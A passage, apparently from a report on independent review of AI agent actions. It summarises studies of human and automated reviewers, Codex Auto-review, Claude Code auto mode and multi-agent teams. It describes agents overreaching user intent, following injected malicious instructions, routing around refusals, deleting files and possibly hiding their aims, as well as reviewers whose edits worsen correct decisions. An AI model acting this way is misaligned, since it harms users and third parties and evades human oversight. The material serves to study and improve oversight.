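Developers rarely explain how independent their checks are. In an August 2026 study of 63 public documents about agents, Shi and DiFranzo found only four that clearly described an independent checker. They counted a checker as independent if it was separate from the part that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Simply calling the same model again was not enough. Of the other documents, 36 described independence partially, 20 were unclear, two showed that it was absent, and the question did not apply to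 one.

One person did the main coding, no second coder tested how consistently the rule worked, and some developers may have unpublished checks. A hospital choosing a reviewer should still ask the questions that Shi and DiFranzo want answered in documents: who or what checks the action, what evidence the checker sees, how that differs from the agent's evidence, and what happens when the check fails.

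### Remedies

Random assignment, which keeps a principal from choosing a lenient reviewer, works only if the available reviewers differ. A random draw between only WCG and Advarra would still send every study to a board backed by private equity. Similarly, a draw among five copies of one model would change very little.

Paying reviewers from a common pool of fees would end their fear of losing a customer, but those paid for each completed review would still earn more by working faster. A salary, or payment for time on duty, would remove that incentive. Reviewers would also need to please whoever runs the pool, so the hospital should not appoint that person.

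A fixed term protects a human reviewer from dismissal after an unwelcome refusal. This protection weakens near the end of the term if the reviewer hopes to be reappointed, which is a reason to allow only one term. An AI reviewer's configuration can similarly be fixed for a set period, so that the pharmacy manager cannot raise the thresholds after a refusal. Someone outside the hospital would need the power to repair a serious fault before the period ended.

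The studies of correlated errors measured one remedy, using a different model family, and its benefit was small. It is still worth using if the second model is as capable as the first. A reviewer with different evidence or a different method may help more. For the antidote order, this could be a fixed check against the poison centre's list of emergency drugs, or a toxicologist who knows which hospitals have stock.

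Publishing refusals would make it harder for a principal to quietly ignore them, and would expose a reviewer who never refused anything. But a reviewer who wants to please the principal does the most damage by approving harmful actions, which a list of refusals would not show. Outsiders would also need to see a sample of approvals, with private details such as patients' names removed.

If only the principal can appeal to a higher panel, the panel can only overturn refusals, and a reviewer who dislikes being overturned will learn to approve. The poison centre should therefore be able to appeal against an approved cancellation, and it would need notice of the approval while the hospital still had antidote.

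## Experiments with human and AI reviewers of agent actions

A reviewer with nothing to gain from an action can still fail to notice that it is harmful. Researchers have begun to measure how often human and AI reviewers make this mistake, and what happens when a reviewer can overrule an agent.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest of these experiments tested approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, where they were prompted to approve commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were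 being evaluated, but not on what.

The human reviewers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The automated reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The number of commands that both blocked can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
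| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a refusal by either the testers or the software had been enough to block a command, the two together would have blocked 943, only six more than the software alone. The testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the software caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

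Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the software's rate stayed the same. Habit probably explains the drop, since a person who has just approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect another harmless one. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

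Anthropic ran the study, sells the product that performed better, and published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, although small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

The choice of human reviewers is a bigger limitation. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no work of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with unsaved work might read prompts more carefully. But developers may also be in more of a hurry than paid testers, and in real use they approve 97 percent of prompts, most of them presumably harmless.

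The harm was also plain from the command itself. A programmer could refuse to erase a company's database without knowing anything more, and Anthropic designed its reviewer to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Cancelling the antidote order looks like any other cancellation, so neither detection rate indicates how often a reviewer would stop it. Anthropic also doesn't report how often harmless commands were blocked in the experiment, which matters because software that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

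The study's testers worked under different conditions from the proposed panel. Each tester saw one dangerous command among a long run of ordinary ones, whereas a panel would see only the actions that the rules for review tiers sent to it, a larger share of which would be dangerous, and would have time to read each one. The earlier worked example assumed that an automated reviewer blocks 80 percent of harmful actions and a panel blocks 95 percent. Anthropic's result makes the 80 percent figure plausible for plainly dangerous commands, but it is not evidence for the panel's 95 percent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

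The fall from 17 to 5 percent still supports the earlier worry that reviewers approve requests without scrutiny as the number of requests grows. It is a reason to limit how many actions each panel member reviews in one sitting.

### When a reviewer may overrule the agent

The proposed reviewer could amend an action as well as block it, for example by cutting the antidote order to four vials instead of cancelling it. Amending an action can turn a good decision into a bad one. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how often AI reviewers do this.

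Each task offered seven options and set two duties, one ranked above the other. The chosen option first had to meet a protected requirement. Among the options that met it, the best was the one that did the most good overall. Ali gave the reviewer a proposal of one of three kinds:

- a correct proposal, which was the best permitted option;
- a rule-breaking proposal, which failed the protected requirement;
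- a compliant proposal that was not the best, because another permitted option did more good.

Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under the first, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever the software could read it. Under the second, it did so only if the reviewer also filled in a record proving that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it. Software checked this record against the task's data. Because both rules used the same review, any difference in the results came from how much authority the reviewer had.

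The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which Ali ran on a single Apple computer. The first 96 tasks involved choosing a policy for seven simulated people that kept one of them reasonably satisfied. The second 96 involved choosing public projects that stayed within a budget and reached enough of a protected group. Each model reviewed every task three times, once with each kind of proposal. The table shows the results when the reviewer had free authority.

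| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled, of 96 | Compliant proposals changed to the best option, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Public projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Public projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 |

Under the proof rule, all of these numbers are zero. Ali points out that this follows from the rule, because nobody can prove a violation that did not happen. The experiment was needed to find out how much harm and how much good the rule prevents. On the policy tasks, reviewers with free authority did a great deal of damage for almost no gain. On the project tasks, the proof rule blocked many improvements, 49 by Qwen and 84 by Mistral. It made almost no difference to how often the reviewers turned a rule-breaking proposal into the best option.

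Which rule is better therefore depends on what the agent usually proposes. Let *π* be the share of proposals of each kind, and *δ* the change in the chance of ending up with the best option when the proof rule replaces free authority. The overall effect is

*π*(correct)·*δ*(correct) + *π*(rule-breaking)·*δ*(rule-breaking) + *π*(compliant)·*δ*(compliant)

If no proposals break the rule, the proof rule gives better results once the share of proposals that are already correct passes a threshold. On the project tasks, that threshold is 46 percent with Qwen as the reviewer and 68 percent with Mistral. On the policy tasks, it is 2 percent with Qwen and 7 percent with Mistral. A hospital whose purchasing agent is usually right should therefore be wary of letting a reviewer rewrite its orders.

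An organisation may care more about avoiding violations than about choosing the best option. On both sets of tasks, the proof rule raised the share of final choices that met the requirement when there were equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal. The gain ranged from one percentage point for Mistral on the policy tasks to 28.5 points for Qwen on the project tasks.

In another test, the models made their own proposals for the policy tasks, and a separate call to the same model reviewed them. Qwen got eight of the 96 right. With free authority, its reviewer corrected two wrong choices but changed seven right ones to wrong ones, so the results were worse than with no reviewer. Mistral's reviewer corrected six and made four right ones wrong. Under the proof rule, Qwen's reviewer corrected one choice and made none worse, while Mistral's did not change the number of best choices.

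The models may have made so many proposals worse because the form always asked them for a recommendation, even though they could recommend the original. Ali tested this on 48 of the policy tasks by letting the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate it because it could not verify the comparison. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 that complied with the rule but could have been improved, and 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one, and three of these replacements broke the rule. However, it brought 47 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals into compliance and found the best option for 30 of the 48 that complied but could have been improved. Neither model escalated any cases.

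A scheme that relies on an automated reviewer to identify difficult cases and refer them to a person could therefore fail without anyone noticing. This is another reason to use a factual checklist to choose which actions a person reviews.

Much stronger models exist and would probably spoil fewer proposals. Task difficulty also mattered. In a simpler version with only one permitted option, Qwen spoiled eight of 96 correct proposals and Mistral spoiled five. The models could usually tell whether an option was allowed, but they were bad at picking the best of several allowed options. The tasks were also tables of numbers with a known right answer, unlike most decisions about real people.

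The results apply less directly to a reviewer who can only refuse, since that reviewer may block a good order but cannot replace it with a bad one. Like the certified facts described earlier, the proof rule would protect the antidote only if someone had already written a requirement to protect it. It would be reasonable to let a reviewer refuse an action on judgment but amend it only with proof or the principal's agreement.

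### Review inside teams of agents

Ali's reviewers saw a whole decision, but when several agents share a job, each reviewer may see only one part of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the instructions, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to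 prioritize.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A team's good result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how it would do on another.

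Srinivasan and colleagues then required every coder to get approval before finishing a piece of work. Depending on the version, the approver was a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let that coder change any file. This helped with most models on the sepsis task, though unevenly. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document before work began that set out what the system had to do to be safe. With both the lead and the document, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, where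 the gap was eight points.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. In the sepsis runs with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to about four points in a statistical model that controlled for these three behaviours.

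This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from transcripts and had information about how each run turned out, which could have biased its labels. The same three behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well. The safety score also rewards caution, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. The experiment shows that a safety lead can keep a team from sacrificing safety for other goals, but not that the lead is good at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

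A third task more closely resembled independent ethics review. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing a car plant's waste to evading sanctions and lending on predatory terms. Some teams had an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the others. With Opus 4.1, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent, while ordinary teams scored lower. An AI judge assigned the scores using criteria based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For most of the newer models, the gap between ordinary teams and single agents was smaller.

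These results seem to conflict with Ali's, since the safety lead had free authority and improved the outcome. This is probably because the lead could run the finished program and see what it did to patients, while Ali's reviewers had to answer once from a table. The lead's model was also stronger. Free authority is probably safer when the reviewer can test a change before making it. Testing is easy with a program but hard with an antidote order, whose effect may not appear for years.

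A hospital might also divide the pharmacy's work among agents, with one listing unused stock, another drafting the cancellations, and a third checking that the forms were correct. All three could do their jobs well and still leave the hospital without the antidote. Someone would have to be responsible for whether the hospital could still treat a poisoned patient. A safety lead on the pharmacy manager's team could take that job, but would still answer to her.

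The study covered only Claude models, and it received support from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where two of its four authors work.

### Language models as research ethics reviewers

Research ethics applications are a better test of ethical judgment than dangerous commands, because the harm is often something the application leaves out. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 100 real applications with identifying details removed. Experts had marked which rules each application broke and where.

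The researchers first gave general-purpose models only the applications. They then added a procedure that breaks the review into small questions. Software turns laws and guidelines into separate rules, each stating who must do what under which conditions, and picks out every rule that could apply to the study. For each rule, it finds the five most relevant passages in the application and has the model judge whether the study complies with the rule. Finally, they used the same procedure with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on about 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics.

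| Reviewer | Share of violations found | Share of its findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 with the procedure | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B with the procedure | 55% | 61% |
| Specially trained Qwen3-8B with the procedure | 94% | 76% |

The procedure made a larger difference than the choice between the two general models. This supports the earlier evidence from animal research committees that reviewers do better with detailed written criteria. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current ones may find far more without help. Most of the applications were fairly standard studies in the life sciences, and the test gave credit only for finding broken rules, not for spotting dangers that no rule covered.

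To deal with that kind of danger, Ding and colleagues built a second system that imitates a full committee. Six AI reviewers, including a lawyer, a doctor and a member of the public, assess the proposal separately and then question an AI that plays the lead researcher. A secretary writes up whatever they cannot resolve. In a test on a family study of a hereditary disease, the simulated committee warned that genetic tests might reveal that a child was not related to a supposed parent, and that the researchers had no plan for telling the family. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model did not mention this.

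Noticing the missing plan is close to what a reviewer would have to do in the antidote case, because nothing in the application itself would have prompted the question. But the evidence is limited, because there were only ten cases, all invented by ethics experts, and Ding and colleagues describe two of them and give no scores.

A smaller 2025 study by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, compared two trained ethicists' reviews of a real research proposal with five reports each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The proposal was to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which children promote beauty products. One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, with only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten AI reports included those three issues, as well as the question of whether going ahead without consent was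 justifiable, which only one ethicist raised.

The models missed two points that the ethicists raised: the environmental impact of using AI tools, and whether the study counted as research on human subjects. The second matters more because it determines whether a research ethics board has authority over the study. A reviewer of agent actions would face a similar question when deciding which tier an action belongs in.

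Every AI report listed between six and nine issues, and Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of the models' answers and has little to do with the proposal. If so, a model might raise as many concerns about an order for bandages as about an order for an antidote. The university's board had approved the study as exempt after its staff checked the precautions against harm. A long list of concerns helps a researcher who is still planning a study, but a reviewer with a veto has to decide which concerns are serious enough to stop it.

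Other tests covered clerical tasks in ethics review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 standard questions to test how accurately three AI systems could check the information sheets in six clinical trial applications against the standards of England's Health Research Authority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could correctly extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese documents. A reviewer of agent actions would need both skills, but neither test required a model to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

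None of these four studies measured how often a model reached the same verdict as a sitting board. That figure would be hard to interpret, because boards often disagree with each other. On cases like those in the English exercises, a model that matched a given committee's verdict 60 percent of the time would agree with it about as often as another committee would.

Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, opposes letting a model decide on ethics applications, however well it scores. She heads the ethics committee of an Austrian research institution and built an AI tool that helps social scientists prepare their applications. She objects that it may be unclear who is responsible if a model's mistake hurts a participant, that committee members may think less carefully after reading a model's report, and that a model trained on one committee's past decisions would copy its prejudices. A scheme for agents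 could address the first objection by naming a person who answers for the reviewer's approvals. The second objection is a reason to have a human panel record its own view before it reads an AI report.

### The missing comparison

These experiments make a good case for letting software stop plainly dangerous commands, because people who click through many prompts miss most of the dangerous ones. They also suggest that a reviewer needs explicit criteria, a view of the whole plan and limits on its power to rewrite decisions. But none of the experiments compared a disinterested human panel with an automated reviewer on ethically difficult actions, and the argument for the strictest review tier depends on that comparison.

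Such an experiment could be fairly small. If the automated reviewer detected 80 percent of harmful actions and the panel detected 95 percent, as before, having each review about 75 harmful actions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Both would also need to review harmless actions that looked similar, so that a reviewer who refused everything would not score best. With 75 of those as well, the panel's fees would be $135,000 at $900 a review.

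Human and AI reviewers should see the same files and have the same power to refuse. Some panels should receive a few cases a day and others many, to test whether trained reviewers also tire. A third group could receive the AI reviewer's report after recording a first opinion, to test whether the report helps them or only makes them agree with it.

The hardest part of these experiments would be deciding which actions were harmful. Past incidents would settle some cases, because investigators already know that a hospital ran out of a drug or that a published accusation was false. The reviewers would see only what someone could have known at the time. Other questions would have no agreed answer, such as whether a large saving justifies a small risk to strangers. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* offers a partial model for testing reviewers on these questions.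 Its researchers wrote 60 medical dilemmas, rated their difficulty, and put each one to five main AI models three times to measure how much the answers varied. The same method would show whether panels or automated reviewers were more consistent on disputed cases, but not which were right.

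## Automated review of actions in deployed agents

Two AI companies added automated reviewers to their coding agents without waiting for such an experiment, and both have published a good deal about how the reviewers work. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Anthropic previewed auto mode, a similar system for Claude Code, in March and made it the default for many users in August. The companies designed these reviewers to prevent accidents and security breaches, not to weigh one person's gain against another's risk.

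### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks its access to the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Under Auto-review, a second AI agent answers the request instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main triggers for review are commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, some uses of outside tools, and visits to new websites. Actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review.

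The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of its tool calls, but not its private reasoning. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), it weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is meant to refuse actions that could leak private data, expose passwords, weaken security or cause irreversible damage.

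After a refusal, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It may continue only in a materially safer way. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. That limit makes it harder for an agent to get a harmful action approved by asking repeatedly.

The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer can refuse it again if the policy doesn't allow users to approve that kind of action.

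### What happened to 10,000 actions

OpenAI illustrated the process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed to leave it, and the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. OpenAI cautions that these ratios depend on the kind of work and how the user sets up the sandbox.

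At the earlier fee of $900 a review, a human panel would cost $648,000 to review all 720 actions but only $2,700 to review the last three. But as with the expedited procedure, the panel would never see the antidote order if the first reviewer mistook it for routine housekeeping.

The snapshot shows how much the reviewer reduces interruptions, but not how many of its decisions were right. Trębacz and colleagues tested its decisions on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and 99.3 percent of harmful actions, of several kinds, prompted by malicious instructions in material the agent had read. If the 90.3 percent rate held in real use and all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, the reviewer would have let through about one harmful action.

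The reviewer also approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This figure is a good measure of how convenient the reviewer is, but people approve almost everything, so it is a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment.

The April reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests, so later versions may detect more. An August update tightened the defaults for models with strong hacking abilities (Vaughan, 2026), and a release on 18 November made further changes to the reviewer (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

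### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Rules written by the user or their organisation apply first, and can allow an action, block it or require an approval prompt. Most file reads, and most edits to files in the working folder, need no review. Nearly everything else goes to a separate model for review, by default Claude Sonnet 5.

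This reviewer normally sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision. Auto-review gives its reviewer more of the agent's own account. Anthropic's reviewer is therefore more independent in the technical sense but has less context. At the pharmacy, it might see the number of the order the agent wants to cancel but not the stock record showing that these are the hospital's last vials.

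The long default list of blocked actions includes sending sensitive data externally, deploying software to production, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and merging code that no human has approved. Some entries protect other people, such as the rule against commands that would affect jobs colleagues are running on a shared computer cluster. But most concern data and computer systems, and publishing the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh would not clearly match any entry.

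When the reviewer blocks an action, it returns the reason to Claude, which can then try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and Claude continues with its other work. If the reviewer gives no verdict, for example because its answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub also blocks an action when an attestation is missing.

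The reviewer also checks work that Claude hands to other agents. It examines the task before the second agent starts, each action that agent takes, and the whole job at the end. The last check is weaker than the others because Claude still receives a suspect report, with a warning attached.

Anthropic tested the original version in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Every action went through a quick first check, and those it flagged went through a slower second check.

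| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed nearly all the false blocks, but it also allowed some harmful actions that the first had caught. The miss rate was estimated from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The default model has changed since then, so the current rate may differ.

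The reviewer can allow a dangerous action if the user consented to it, so it has to judge how far that consent extends. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and later versions of Claude Code extended this to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week. One exception relevant to the pharmacy is that organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, though their staff can switch to auto mode.

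### Plans and prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users see a plan before work starts, and it describes what the agent is trying to do, so they can object to the aim or the method. A prompt in the middle of the job may show only one command, and refusing it delays the rest of the work.

The gap arises partly because people can reject a plan in Claude Code, tell Claude what to change and wait for a new version. Many rejections are therefore probably requests for revision unrelated to safety. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one, whereas prompts appear without being requested. The figures show that people engage more with plans, but not that they catch more harm.

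Even so, they support reviewing plans, as research ethics boards do. Boards, too, spend much of their effort requesting changes, and they can consider how a study's parts fit together. A reviewer reading a plan to cancel eighty standing orders could see the combined effect on the hospital's emergency stock, which no single cancellation would show. But the plan would have to name each drug, not just state a general rule.

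Plan review also interrupts people less often, which gives them less reason to switch it off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts. About 62 percent of users had tried that mode or had turned off prompts for some commands. Nearly half had written rules that allowed certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff.

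Human review of a plan can be combined with automated review of its steps. A user who approves a plan in Claude Code can let the agent carry it out in auto mode, where software checks the steps. For high-risk work, an outside reviewer could judge the plan in place of the user.

### Harm in real sessions

Besides its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only those from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting records from a live database.

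Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode is plausibly safer, given how rarely the paid testers stopped a dangerous command. But these figures don't measure how much safer it is, because they cover only flagged sessions.

Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would have been harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly more harm overall. These counts are invented, and the real ones might favour auto mode even more than the percentages do. Anthropic published neither the number of sessions nor the share it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual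 approval may have been working on more delicate systems.

A grader may overlook the same harm as the reviewer, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. This would make automated review look better than it is. Anthropic did not report a comparison with human grades.

For ethics review, the larger omission is harm that the user did request. If the pharmacy manager specifically told an agent to cancel the antidote order and a patient died, the death would not count towards either percentage.

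Another test gives clearer evidence that protections can help, but only against outside attackers. At Anthropic's request, the company Trajectory Labs exposed several agents to malicious instructions 720 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the harmful action in 19 percent of attempts with full access to the computer, and in 5.8 percent under Auto-review. The sandbox may account for some of that drop. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so the reviewer had little to prevent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

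### How disinterested the reviewers are

Neither reviewer gains anything from an action, and both are separate from the agent that proposes it. This separation matters because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. But a reviewer also has to be independent of the principal, and the case that these two are is much weaker.

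Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user has explicitly asked for them. This is sensible only when the user alone would bear any loss. Users can also rewrite the reviewer's policy, unless their employer has set one. In recent versions of Claude Code, they can choose which model reviews the actions.

Anthropic's reviewer follows a similar rule for most dangers. According to Anthropic, a "soft" block is lifted if the user's message specifically describes the action. A request to clean up a project, for example, would not be specific enough to authorise overwriting its shared history. In the case of the antidote order, the reviewer might well decide that "stop paying for unused stock" does not cover cancelling a particular drug, and block the cancellation. If the manager then named the drug and told the agent to go ahead, the reviewer would lift the block. This check is useful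 because it ensures that the manager consented, but her consent would still decide the matter.

"Hard denies" apply whatever the user says. The only one built into auto mode covers data exfiltration (sending code, passwords or other sensitive material to an outside destination). Among the documented products, this rule is the nearest equivalent to the requirement that a research ethics board find a study's risks reasonable even if every subject would consent to them. It often protects the user's own organisation, but it can also protect outsiders whose personal details are in the data.

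A user can get around a hard deny by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, and can also replace the built-in rule. But an organisation can add hard denies that its staff cannot remove, and can set separate rules that block an action in every mode. A hospital could use these to stop its agents from cancelling orders for any drug on the poison centre's emergency list. The pharmacy manager could not lift such a rule, but the hospital could, and the hospital also benefits from the saving.

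In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had looked into a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without the sandbox or Auto-review. Those users mostly put their own files at risk. A principal who turned off a reviewer that protected third parties would be accepting a risk on those people's behalf, so the principal should not be able to turn it off.

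Some people already apply a stricter standard when others are affected. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. OpenAI requires users to approve payments before its personal agents can make them through ChatGPT Wallet. The user has to check the seller, the items and the total, then confirm with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). In both cases, the principal still approves the action.

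Both companies warn that their systems do not guarantee safety. OpenAI's testers got Auto-review to approve commands it should have refused, and the company says the system is not a defence against a model that hides its aims.

### How a reviewer changes the balance of power

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how much power a reviewer takes from an agent. They listed 599 things a coding agent might do, such as reading a private file or changing a live application, and worked out who had to take part before each one could happen. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, a half if it needs one other participant, a third if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its overall score is the average across all 599 outcomes.

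With full access, the agent in Codex can achieve all 599 outcomes alone, so it scores 1. When it needs approval to leave the sandbox, it can achieve 318 alone, 279 need a second party, and two become impossible. Outcomes that need a second party count half, so the score falls to (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. The table also covers Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which can add an AI reviewer to any of its modes.

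| Setting | Agent | User | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | none | none |
| Codex, user approves | 0.764 | 0.233 | none |
| Codex, Auto-review | 0.764 | none | 0.457 |
| Gemini CLI, almost no prompts | 0.916 | 0.006 | none |
| The same, with AI reviewer | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 |
| Gemini CLI, default prompts | 0.527 | 0.395 | none |
| The same, with AI reviewer | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.320 |

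The shift is clearest in Gemini CLI with almost no prompts. Adding a reviewer there roughly halves the agent's score and gives the reviewer nearly as much power as the agent, because almost everything now requires both of them. The agent can still achieve the same 552 outcomes if the reviewer agrees.

In Codex, the effect of Auto-review depends on what it replaces. Switching from full access reduces the agent's power, while switching from manual approval leaves the agent's score unchanged and transfers the user's part in the decision to the reviewer.

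The AI reviewer in Codex also scores higher than the user it replaces, because it has its own tools. It can achieve 134 of the outcomes without the agent, mostly by reading protected information. This access lets a reviewer check facts itself and rely less on the agent's account, but it also means that someone has to limit the access of another AI system.

These scores describe what could happen, regardless of how often it does. Nearly half of the achievable outcomes in Codex need a second party, but only about 7 percent of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot did, because most work is routine. The scores also give reading a file the same weight as destroying a database, and they can understate the power of a veto. In Gemini CLI's default mode, adding a reviewer lowers the user's score from 0.395 to 0.263, although the user can still refuse exactly the same actions.

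Adding agents does not by itself add checks. Chen and colleagues found that in Codex, helpers started by the agent receive the same powers as the agent, so each helper can also act alone. Restricting a tool may not help either. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that limits ordinary file editing, but the agent can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode because it keeps other tools that do the same work.

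The scores also don't depend on how careful or independent a reviewer is. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent's own model and approves every request would lower the agent's score as much as a toxicologist who reads each one.

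## AI ethics boards at universities and technology companies

An automated reviewer provides no protection if the principal can switch it off. Human boards that review AI work have a similar weakness, because the university or company whose work they judge usually set them up and can ignore or close them. These boards review projects and products, so their histories are better evidence about approving systems and classes of tasks than about approving single actions.

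### Stanford's condition on research grants

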